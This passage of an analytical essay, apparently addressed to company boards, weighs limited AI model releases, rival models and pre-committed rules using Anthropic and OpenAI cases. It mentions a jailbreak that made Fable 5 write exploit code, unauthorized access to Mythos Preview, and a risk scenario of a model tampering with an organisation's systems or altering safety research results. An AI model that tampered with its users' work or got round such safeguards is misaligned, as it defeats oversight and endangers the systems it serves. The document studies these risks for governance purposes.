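If the board gives the worried group a weight of w, the expected value of a limited release is 0.78 − 0.98w, in billions of dollars. That is better than a full release when w is above 11.6%, and better than refusal when w is below 79.6%. A board using minimax regret also chooses the limited release, because its largest regret is $1.02bn, against $1.8bn for refusal. A board using maximin still refuses, because a limited release could lose $0.2bn.

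### If the restriction removes less risk than claimed

These results depend on the assumption that a limited release keeps 10% of the risk. Its break-even probability is 1% times the share of the benefit it keeps, divided by the share of the risk it keeps. The table holds the share of the benefit at 40% and varies the share of the risk.

| Share of risk that remains | Break-even probability | Value if the calmer group is right | Value if the worried group is right | Limited release is best if w is between |
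|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | +$0.79bn | +$0.3bn | 10.8% and 100% |
| 10% | 4% | +$0.78bn | −$0.2bn | 11.6% and 79.6% |
| 20% | 2% | +$0.76bn | −$1.2bn | 13.3% and 38.8% |
| 30% | 1.3% | +$0.74bn | −$2.2bn | 15.5% and 25.2% |
| 40% | 1% | +$0.72bn | −$3.2bn | never |

In the last row, the limited release is a smaller version of the full one, with 40% of both the gain and the loss. At w = 30%, a board that believes 10% of the risk remains expects to gain $0.49bn, but if 40% remains, it should expect to lose $0.46bn. The release team will usually supply the estimate of remaining risk, so the directors should ask how the team measured it and whether anyone was trying to get around the restriction during the measurement.

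A limited release is worth more if it shows which group is right. Suppose the benefits and risks arrive evenly over 12 months, and six months of limited release settle the question. The company then releases the model fully if the calmer group was right and withdraws it otherwise. This plan is worth $1.29bn if the calmer group is right and −$0.1bn if the worried group is. At w = 10%, its expected value is $1.15bn, compared with $0.82bn for an immediate full release, so even a board that would have chosen full release does better by starting with a limited one. But six months of trouble-free use by carefully chosen customers might settle very little, because those customers are not the people the worried experts fear.

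### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* sets out the terms of the limited access it offered instead. Anthropic let eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software use the model to defend their systems. It also offered up to $100m in usage credits.

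In the system card, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic explained that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. This skill helped defenders but could speed up attacks if everyone had it. In a footnote, Anthropic added that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic therefore made the choice outside its written rules, which also left open when it should lift the limits.

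Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report published on May 22, gave the first results. Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the possible serious flaws the model found there and confirmed that 90.6% were real.

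Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had patches, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance, which included flaws of every severity, counted 97 patched out of 1,596 disclosed. This is partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Even so, finding a flaw protects no one until it is patched, so a board that counts 40% of the benefit for such a programme should base that figure on patches.

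Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold them, since publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. But a board could have an outside expert check the data in confidence, which would answer most of the objection.

Anthropic learned from Glasswing what the model could do and how slowly defenders can respond. It learned much less about how criminals might attack the safeguards, because the partners were securing their own software and had no reason to try. The evidence for a wider release had to come from elsewhere. On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like this. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, describing it as a Mythos-class model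 whose safeguards were now robust enough.

Anthropic had been working on those safeguards for months, so the change was less sudden than it looks from the dates. Classifiers pass risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside bug hunters found no universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks with the classifiers on, but nobody in that test was trying to evade them, so the bug hunters' result is better evidence of how much risk remains.

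Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, at first went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic has widened access to its Mythos-class models by admitting more users and by blocking less. Before Mythos 5 came out, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing. In August it put Mythos 5 into its security product, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Each step changes the share of the risk that remains, so a board that approved the first version should see a new estimate after each one.

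### The limits on Astra

OpenAI limited who could use GPT-6 Astra, and for what, when it released the model in September 2026, having rated it Critical for its ability to attack well-protected systems unaided. The general version refused more requests, and a small group of testers got first access for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI then planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Daybreak had gained two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue offered the company's general model without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red offered a specialised model for checking whether a flaw is exploitable. Fortune (2026) reported that approved Daybreak customers could use Astra for common defensive tasks at launch.

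OpenAI's reason was similar to Anthropic's. One of its researchers, Fouad Matin, told reporters that these abilities would help defenders but could make attackers more effective without the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, which quotes him, reports that OpenAI accepted that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

The restrictions also inconvenienced ordinary customers. OpenAI applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered higher risk, and its monitors could stop a task that looked unauthorised. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes stop harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered launch frustrated users, and that chief executive Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access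 soon.

Astra's first weeks therefore mainly showed how much friction a restriction creates. The September 1 announcement did not estimate how much risk the limits would remove, which a board would need to know for the calculation above. OpenAI refined its approach in November, when *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a security model for Daybreak customers, trained to stay within the scope a researcher sets. With such a model, the company no longer relies only on choosing the right users, but it still has to test whether the model stays within that scope.

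### Making the step reversible

The case for a limited release assumes that the company can reverse it in time. It can do so only if its monitoring would detect the harm, it has decided beforehand what would make it withdraw the model, and it is still able to do so.

Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an exception for some vetted security customers who already had agreements that Anthropic would store none of their data. Those agreements remain in force until a new monitoring system is ready. The company may therefore have the fewest records on some of the people with access to the most dangerous functions.

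The release of Mythos Preview had already shown how monitoring can fall short. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a few members of a private online forum had reached the model the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, that the group had guessed the model's location, and that it still had access. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The group reportedly launched no attacks, but that depended on who had gained access.

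David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 100 users and about 95% with 3,000. Good monitoring can offset some of this risk. If it stops half of the remaining serious attempts before they do damage, the share of risk in the example falls from 10% to 5%. The limited release is then worth at least $0.3bn on either group's estimate, and even a board using maximin could approve it.

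Events in June showed the need for preset triggers. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 12 the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company had found that weaker public models could do the same things. There was no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies a recall, so the two sides argued about one while the models were offline.

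Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations at once. It does not promise to withdraw the model, so a board would have to add that commitment.

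A trigger should name an event, a response and a time limit. For example, the company could suspend a partner within an hour if an unapproved person gets in through its account, and withdraw the advanced functions from everyone if testers confirm a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists responses that could suit milder events, such as stricter blocking, lower usage limits and a lower access tier. Triggers can be sensitive because a pause is cheap: suspending the limited release in the example for a week costs about $15m, which is worthwhile if it removes more than a one-in-13,000 chance of severe harm.

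Anthropic did show that it could withdraw a model. It received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it shut off both models late that day. But it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it had to cut off everyone, and most users waited until July 1 or later to regain access. A company that knows who its users are can withdraw a model from some of them without affecting the rest, an advantage of small releases that shrinks as the release widens.

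### Risks that access limits do not reach

Theft of a model's weights bypasses every restriction on customers. The thief can run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and the developer cannot withdraw access, so theft is as irreversible as publishing the weights. In its April plan, OpenAI treated insiders and outside intruders as equally serious threats. Offering a model through other companies' cloud services, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, may create more places to steal it from.

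Internal use starts before any outsider gets access. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, weeks before the partners did. The company was worried enough about damage to its own systems that it held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use, which it had never done before. A separate Anthropic risk assessment considers a model that tampers with the systems or decisions of an organisation that uses it, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Limiting the number of outside customers does not reduce that danger inside Anthropic.

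In the running example, p covers only harm that follows from the release. If theft and internal use carry a further 0.5% chance of severe harm, they add $1bn to the expected loss, and refusing release would not remove that $1bn. This risk is therefore a reason to improve security or pause internal use, not to prefer refusal to a limited release. The directors need to decide on those measures separately.

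Withdrawing a model also cannot prevent harm done before anyone detects it. Quick detection matters more as models get faster, and a weekly log review that would have been adequate for an earlier model could miss an entire attack.

### Accelerated drug approval

American drug regulators have long used a similar compromise. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure, such as tumour shrinkage, but the company must then run further trials to confirm that patients benefit. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) reports that drugs have reached patients about three years earlier this way, and that between 15% and 20% of these approvals are withdrawn after later trials show no benefit.

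AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes what happened to 46 approvals for cancer drugs granted between 2013 and 2017, all of which had at least five years for confirmation. After a median of 6.3 years, 22% had left the market and 15% were still in trials. Oncology Nursing News (2024) gives the counts:

| Outcome of 46 accelerated approvals | Number |
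|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Confirmatory trials still running | 7 |

Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) reports that only 20 of the 46 drugs (43%) had been shown to help patients live longer or better. At least nine drugs therefore gained regular approval without this evidence, partly because the FDA increasingly accepted further indirect measures as confirmation. If experts had disagreed about attackers, an AI company could make the same mistake by widening a release because its first customers were satisfied.

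Unfavorable results were also slow to emerge. Over the period studied, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time to full approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, found that drugs whose later trials showed a high benefit won full approval after a median of 2.34 years, against 3.91 for the others. Low benefit or safety concerns at the first approval were associated with delayed confirmatory studies. One plausible reason is that a company already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that might end the sales. An AI company has the same reason to delay testing once a limited release brings in money.

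A model may be replaced within a year, so a confirmation process as slow as the FDA's would finish after the model was obsolete. The directors should choose the confirming test and set its date before the limited release begins, and make withdrawal the default if the test does not happen. They can also make the test harder than drug regulators can by paying skilled attackers to target the restricted version while the first customers use it.

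### Does it settle anything, and for whom?

Limited release is an easy option for a divided board. It gives the calmer directors a launch and the worried ones restrictions, and nobody has to name a value for w. Critics can fairly say that it leaves the dispute unresolved, and that commercial pressure will tend to loosen the restrictions without anyone deciding that the model is safe.

In the example, directors whose values of w range from 12% to 79% can all rationally vote for the limited release, so they don't need to settle their disagreement about danger first. They do need to agree that the restriction removes about 90% of the risk, because if it removes only 60%, limited release is not the best choice at any value of w. It is easier to test how well the restriction works than how dangerous the model is, since the company can hire people to try to break in, but the critics are right if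 the directors skip that test.

The other complaint is that the company chooses who benefits. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services also sold access to Mythos Preview, were among the first to get it, while smaller firms and hospitals had to wait. In its plan that April, OpenAI argued that confining such models to a few approved partners was a mistake because attackers would not wait, and that helping "a handful of chosen users" would not bring the greatest public benefit. Altman dismissed Anthropic's promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Five months later OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, which suggests that companies find it easier to object to limited release before they have such a model themselves.

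Anthropic replies that its partners maintain software that billions of people rely on, so their repairs protect everyone else too. That is a good reason to give them access first, provided the patches arrive, but a weaker reason to keep others out for long, because a water utility also needs to check its own systems. OpenAI planned in April to reach such organisations through security firms and other intermediaries, and in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* it committed $1bn to subsidised access, training and support for those that protect essential services. Both companies now let organisations apply for access. A board can go further by publishing the criteria, giving reasons for each rejection and asking someone without a commercial stake to hear appeals.

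## Whether a rival's model changes the decision

The calculations so far have valued refusal at zero, which assumes that nothing happens when a company holds a model back. But a rival may release something similar a few weeks later. The public would then face much the same danger, and the company would have lost customers. A release team that argues this way is asking the directors to judge the release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that already posed by other models.

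The argument that a rival's model reduces the added harm of a release is sound when anyone can already download an equally capable model that has no safeguards, because a second one gives attackers nothing new. The argument is weaker when the rival hasn't released its model yet. It can also justify almost any release if directors discount the harm that would happen anyway but not the benefit that would happen anyway.

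### Counting harm and benefit the same way

Suppose a rival has a model exactly as dangerous and useful as the one in the running example, and has a 90% chance of releasing it if the company holds back. Suppose also that once one model is available, the other adds no harm or benefit. The company's release then makes a difference only in the 10% of cases in which the rival would not have released its model. If p is the probability of severe harm from a release, the company's release adds 20p billion dollars of expected harm instead of 200p billion.

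A release team that sets this against the full $2bn benefit gets a net value of 2 − 20p, in billions of dollars. The break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%, which is above every expert's estimate. The release seems to be worth $1.98bn if the calmer group is right and $1bn if the worried group is right, so their disagreement no longer affects the decision.

But in nine cases out of ten the customers would have had the rival's model too, so the added benefit is only $0.2bn. The release is worth $(0.2 − 20p)bn, and the break-even probability is again 1%. The release gains $0.18bn on the calmer estimate and loses $0.8bn on the worried one. Both figures are a tenth of the originals, and the break-even weight on the worried group is still 18.4%. The rival's plans reduce the stakes but don't change the choice between release and refusal.

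The release team's version leaves out harm that the world might suffer anyway, but counts sales that the company would otherwise lose to the rival as a benefit. Directors owe something to shareholders, so they may want to count those sales, but they should do so openly. If the company would take $0.25bn of profit from the rival when both models are on sale, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.25 = $0.425bn, and the break-even probability is about 2.1%. The worried group's 5% is still well above that.

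Smaller stakes affect whether to wait. The delay in the earlier example cost $300m, of which $50m was for the test and $250m was lost use. If customers will probably have the rival's model anyway, the lost use falls to $25m and the delay costs $75m. Waiting for a perfect test is then best when w is between about 9% and 58%, instead of between 3.75% and 83%.

### When the two models are not equivalent

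Two companies' models are rarely interchangeable. Let b and r be the shares of the company's benefit and danger that the rival's release would replace, and let q be the probability that the rival releases its model. The break-even probability is 1% × (1 − qb)/(1 − qr). When b and r are equal, q cancels out, so directors who believe the models are equivalent don't need to argue about how likely the rival is to release. The table keeps q at 90%.

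| The rival's model replaces | Break-even probability | Value if the calmer group is right | Value if the worried group is right | Board releases if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the benefit, all the danger | 1% | +$0.18bn | −$0.8bn | 18.4% |
| Half the benefit, half the danger | 1% | +$0.99bn | −$4.4bn | 18.4% |
| Half the benefit, all the danger | 5.5% | +$1.08bn | +$0.1bn | always releases |
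| All the benefit, half the danger | 0.18% | +$0.09bn | −$5.3bn | 1.7% |
| None of the benefit, all the danger | 10% | +$1.98bn | +$1bn | always releases |

The bottom row is the release team's original calculation. Counting the full benefit means assuming that the rival's model will be as dangerous as the company's and of no use to anyone.

When the danger is misuse, a rival's model can be a reason to hold back. If the rival releases, the company's own release may add little benefit but most of its danger, because a customer needs only one good model while an attacker can try them all. The worried group's 5% risk estimate assumes a 20% chance that the safeguards fail. If two companies' safeguards fail independently, the chance that at least one set fails is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The second release then raises the risk from 5% to 9%, nearly as large an increase as the first. With a 90% chance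 that the rival releases, the company's release would add $0.2bn of benefit and $8.2bn of expected harm. Even on the calmer group's figures, it would be worth only about $9m.

The argument for release is strongest when the rival's model has the same dangerous ability and much weaker safeguards. Attackers would use the rival's model, so r is close to 1, and the company's model may still be better for ordinary work. A rival's release can also make the company's model more valuable to defenders, who now have more to defend against. That is a good reason to release it to defenders only, which needn't give attackers another model to try.

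### What OpenAI's clause allows

The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers cases where another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical ability in an area OpenAI tracks, without comparable safeguards. High ability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical ability opens a new one. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that last claim.

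OpenAI's clause is narrower than the release team's argument. It requires that the event has already occurred, so a 90% forecast wouldn't satisfy it. It also lets OpenAI change only the safeguards. The company measures dangerous biological ability against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model can't move OpenAI's model below the threshold.

The third condition limits OpenAI less than it seems to. Suppose a rival's safeguards fail 40% of the time and OpenAI's fail 20% of the time. OpenAI could let its own failure rate rise to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. On the worried group's other figures, and if failures are independent, the chance of severe harm from at least one of the models would rise from 13% to 14.5%, adding $3bn of expected harm in the running example. Only the first condition could prevent the change, and OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase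 counts as "meaningful".

The same document also lets rivals' models affect decisions under looser conditions. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards suffice, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. This step requires neither a public acknowledgement nor safeguards stricter than the rival's. A rival's model could therefore influence a recommendation without OpenAI invoking the marginal risk clause, and directors should ask whether one did. The wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI may change it in the rewrite that Constantin reported in August 2026.

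### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The version of its policy in force since July 8, 2026 requires more disclosure if Anthropic judges that the risk from AI systems across the industry is high and justifies going ahead "based partly" on marginal risk. Its Risk Report must then include a comparison with competitors' abilities and safeguards, the comparison's role in the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what the company did to warn the public and seek regulation. The report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision.

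The difference between "partly" and "a major role" determines whether the directors have to vote, and the policy doesn't define it. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy and also approves the report with the chief executive. The people whose decision the board would review may therefore decide whether the board reviews it. The approval rule also mentions only the periodic Risk Report, not the separate analysis that Anthropic publishes when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

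Anthropic commits to disclosing when it considers its models' absolute risk significant, even if their marginal risk is small. This is a useful protection because a board that sees only the marginal figure can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one whose rivals are about as dangerous.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. If it clearly leads with a highly capable model but lacks a strong safety argument, it promises to delay, but only for as long as it thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

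None of these covers a close race with careless rivals, when directors are most likely to hear arguments about marginal risk. In other situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but it already had that freedom, and the clarification doesn't commit it to anything.

It may also be hard to tell when the appendix applies. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, for example by helping to double the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the future models it expected. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not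 met it. Both statements can be true. The promise to delay also applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which a company with strong rivals will seldom have.

Outside reviewers may disagree with the company about whether its models have crossed such thresholds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined part of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

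### The race to be first

If a company releases a model because it expects its rival to, the rival may release for the same reason. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

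If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose 50% and five teams each choose 20%, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the two teams minded each other's success half as much (e = 0.5), they would take full precautions.

Knowing more about rivals increases the danger. When every team's skill is public, a leader that is ahead of the next team by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, because any more caution would make it worthwhile for the second team to cut its own safety and overtake. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the average chance of disaster is 67% instead of 50%.

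The model supports Anthropic's choice to make its firmest promise for when it is far ahead, since a company with a large lead can take full safety precautions without losing the race. It also predicts trouble as the lead shrinks and the promise lapses. But it makes the strong assumption that there is one prize and one winner, while real companies release a series of AI models and share the market.

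Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the version of the race model where nobody knows anyone's skill, the race becomes safer when a team drops out. Going from three teams to two raises the safety level from 33% to 50%. The two accounts conflict because the model's teams are all equally willing to cut corners, while Anthropic's claim requires that the company that stops is more careful than those that continue, and that its departure does little to relieve the pressure on them.

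Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a more hopeful mechanism, the "Race to the Top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he writes that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He believes this works best for the leading company, and admits that leading also speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. A board should remember this footnote when told that a few weeks' delay would cost the company all its influence.

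### Critics and replies

The most basic objection is that every company can use the argument at once. Suppose five companies have equivalent models and each is sure that at least one of the others will release. Each correctly concludes that its own release adds nothing, so all five release. By the worried group's estimate, the public then bears an expected harm of $10bn that no company counts as its own. If each board counted a fifth of the harm and a fifth of the benefit, its break-even probability would be 1%, the same as for a company with no rivals.

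Others object that such clauses let a company's standards follow those of its worst competitor. OpenAI says in its clause that it will stay more protective than the other developer, to avoid a race to the bottom. That keeps OpenAI from being the worst, but the minimum falls again if a still more careless developer appears. Anthropic's appendix avoids this problem by committing the company to match competitors only when they are careful, but this means Anthropic promises little when they aren't.

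GovAI notes that under Anthropic's first policy, the company would have paused if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability. GovAI is concerned that the new version, which promises less, lets the company call industry-wide risk unacceptable and still proceed, and that concern is fair. Anthropic replies that society cares about total risk, which one company's pause might not reduce. But it conceded in July that the situation it fears, in which careful developers stop and careless ones continue, had not yet arisen.

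Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, distinguishes relative from absolute standards when he writes that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". The companies' commercial interests make the critics more suspicious. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that both companies published calls for a global slowdown in June, and that both released flagship models and filed to go public in the same fortnight. This is consistent with hypocrisy, but also with each company preferring to slow down if the other did.

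Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. But he also thinks companies need to slow down, and Anthropic has done so alone. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 technical staff from model development to safety projects. No specific incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

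These decisions suggest that a company near the front can pause for some weeks without serious harm, even if no rival has agreed to do the same. They are much weaker evidence about a year-long pause. Amodei wants laws that would limit the pace for everyone. Such laws would remove most of the problem because no company would have to guess whether the others will wait.

### Evidence to ask for

The decision depends mainly on the difference between b and r, so directors should ask about that difference before they ask how likely the rival is to release. Staff can test a rival's public model for the dangerous ability, using the same tests they ran on their own model and trying as hard to draw the ability out. They should also try to break its safeguards. If the rival's model gives attackers everything the company's would, r is high. A benchmark score, a press release or general talk of the rival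 "catching up" can't establish that.

The benefit of release should also be measured against what the rival's model already provides. A release team may argue that the rival's model is good enough for attackers but that customers still badly need the company's. This may be true, since a model can be excellent at hacking and poor at everything else. But the team should have to give evidence for both claims, because together they sharply raise the break-even probability.

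Claims about unreleased models deserve much more doubt. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data for a study of how far AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen it, so a competitor's staff, who haven't, are mostly guessing.

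Directors should also ask what the rival will do if the company holds back, and when. In 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April, and OpenAI delayed Astra in August and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Assuming that the other company would release at once would have been wrong each time. But Anthropic released a model of the same class two months after Mythos Preview, and Astra came out within weeks, so companies that held back have often released later. Suppose a model is useful for 12 months and the rival has a 90% chance of following after three. Holding back then removes a quarter of the harm and benefit for certain and, on average, a tenth of the rest, or 32.5% in all. On the worried group's estimate, release loses $2.6bn, instead of the $0.8bn it would lose if the rival had the same chance of following at once.

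An independent evaluator with access to several companies could compare their models and safeguards without passing on secrets. Amodei has proposed that companies give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. It would help a board to know that a rival's safeguards are as strong as its own. But if the race model is right, evaluators should not tell boards exactly who is ahead, because that could encourage both sides to cut corners.

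A board needs the outside opinion before it votes. Anthropic's policy has the company send the Risk Report to external reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, and asks them to comment within 30 days, so the directors could approve a case based on marginal risk before reading any criticism of it. Anthropic says it is working towards finishing the review first. In the meantime, its directors can wait for the review before voting.

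Any approval that relies on a rival's model should name that model and lapse if the facts change. If the rival withdraws the model, or strengthens its safeguards until attackers would rather use the company's, the company's model will add more risk than the board approved.

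## Fixing the rule before a dispute arises

A board can set its conditions for release each time a dispute arises, or adopt a default in advance and apply it to every disputed model. A default adopted early is harder to relax on launch day, but deciding case by case lets directors use what they have learned in the meantime.

### Why a board might bind itself

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the classic argument for commitment in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for levees. But once the houses are there, its best choice is to protect them. Builders can foresee this, so they build. A government that makes the best choice at every moment can therefore end up worse off than one that keeps to a rule, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

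A release team can reason like the builders. Suppose that safeguards built during development would cost $0.2bn and halve the risk in the running example, and that the board gives the worried experts a weight (w) of 10%. Release without the safeguards is still worth $0.82bn, so a board that judges the case on its merits will approve it. A team that expects approval and wants to launch early has little reason to build the safeguards. If the board has bound itself to refuse any model without them, the team builds them and release is worth $1.21bn after their cost. The rule works by committing the directors to a refusal they would regret. If the team doesn't believe them and leaves out the safeguards, the directors must refuse the release and lose the $0.82bn.

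The directors in that example judge the risk correctly. Under launch pressure they may not, because the company has already announced a date and signed customers, which makes a warning easier to discount. If pressure makes them halve the weight w they would otherwise give the worried experts, they will release the model whenever w is below 37%, instead of only when it is below 18.4%. This costs an average of $165m per decision if every value of w is equally likely. A limit agreed beforehand is also easier to defend than one proposed on the eve of a launch, as Thiokol's limit was before the Challenger accident.

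AI companies face real pressure not to delay, though investors may add less of it than directors fear. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, 11 days after the company went public. One day's share price is only weak evidence that markets don't always punish caution.

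### Why an early rule may fit badly

Suppose a board refuses any release when w is above 18.4%, and its next model is like the earlier $8bn one, with a break-even weight of about 80%. Keeping the old limit loses an average of $1.84bn per decision, compared with $204m for a pressured board that halves every weight. When some models are worth $2bn and the rest $8bn, the old limit does better than the pressured board only if fewer than about one model in 11 is worth $8bn.

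The board can avoid much of this by adopting the break-even formula, G/(G + L), once and estimating the gain G and the loss L for each model. This gives the release team a reason to exaggerate G, so someone else should estimate it, before anyone knows the results of the safety tests.

### How Anthropic loosened its rule

Anthropic has tried both approaches. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out levels of ability and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

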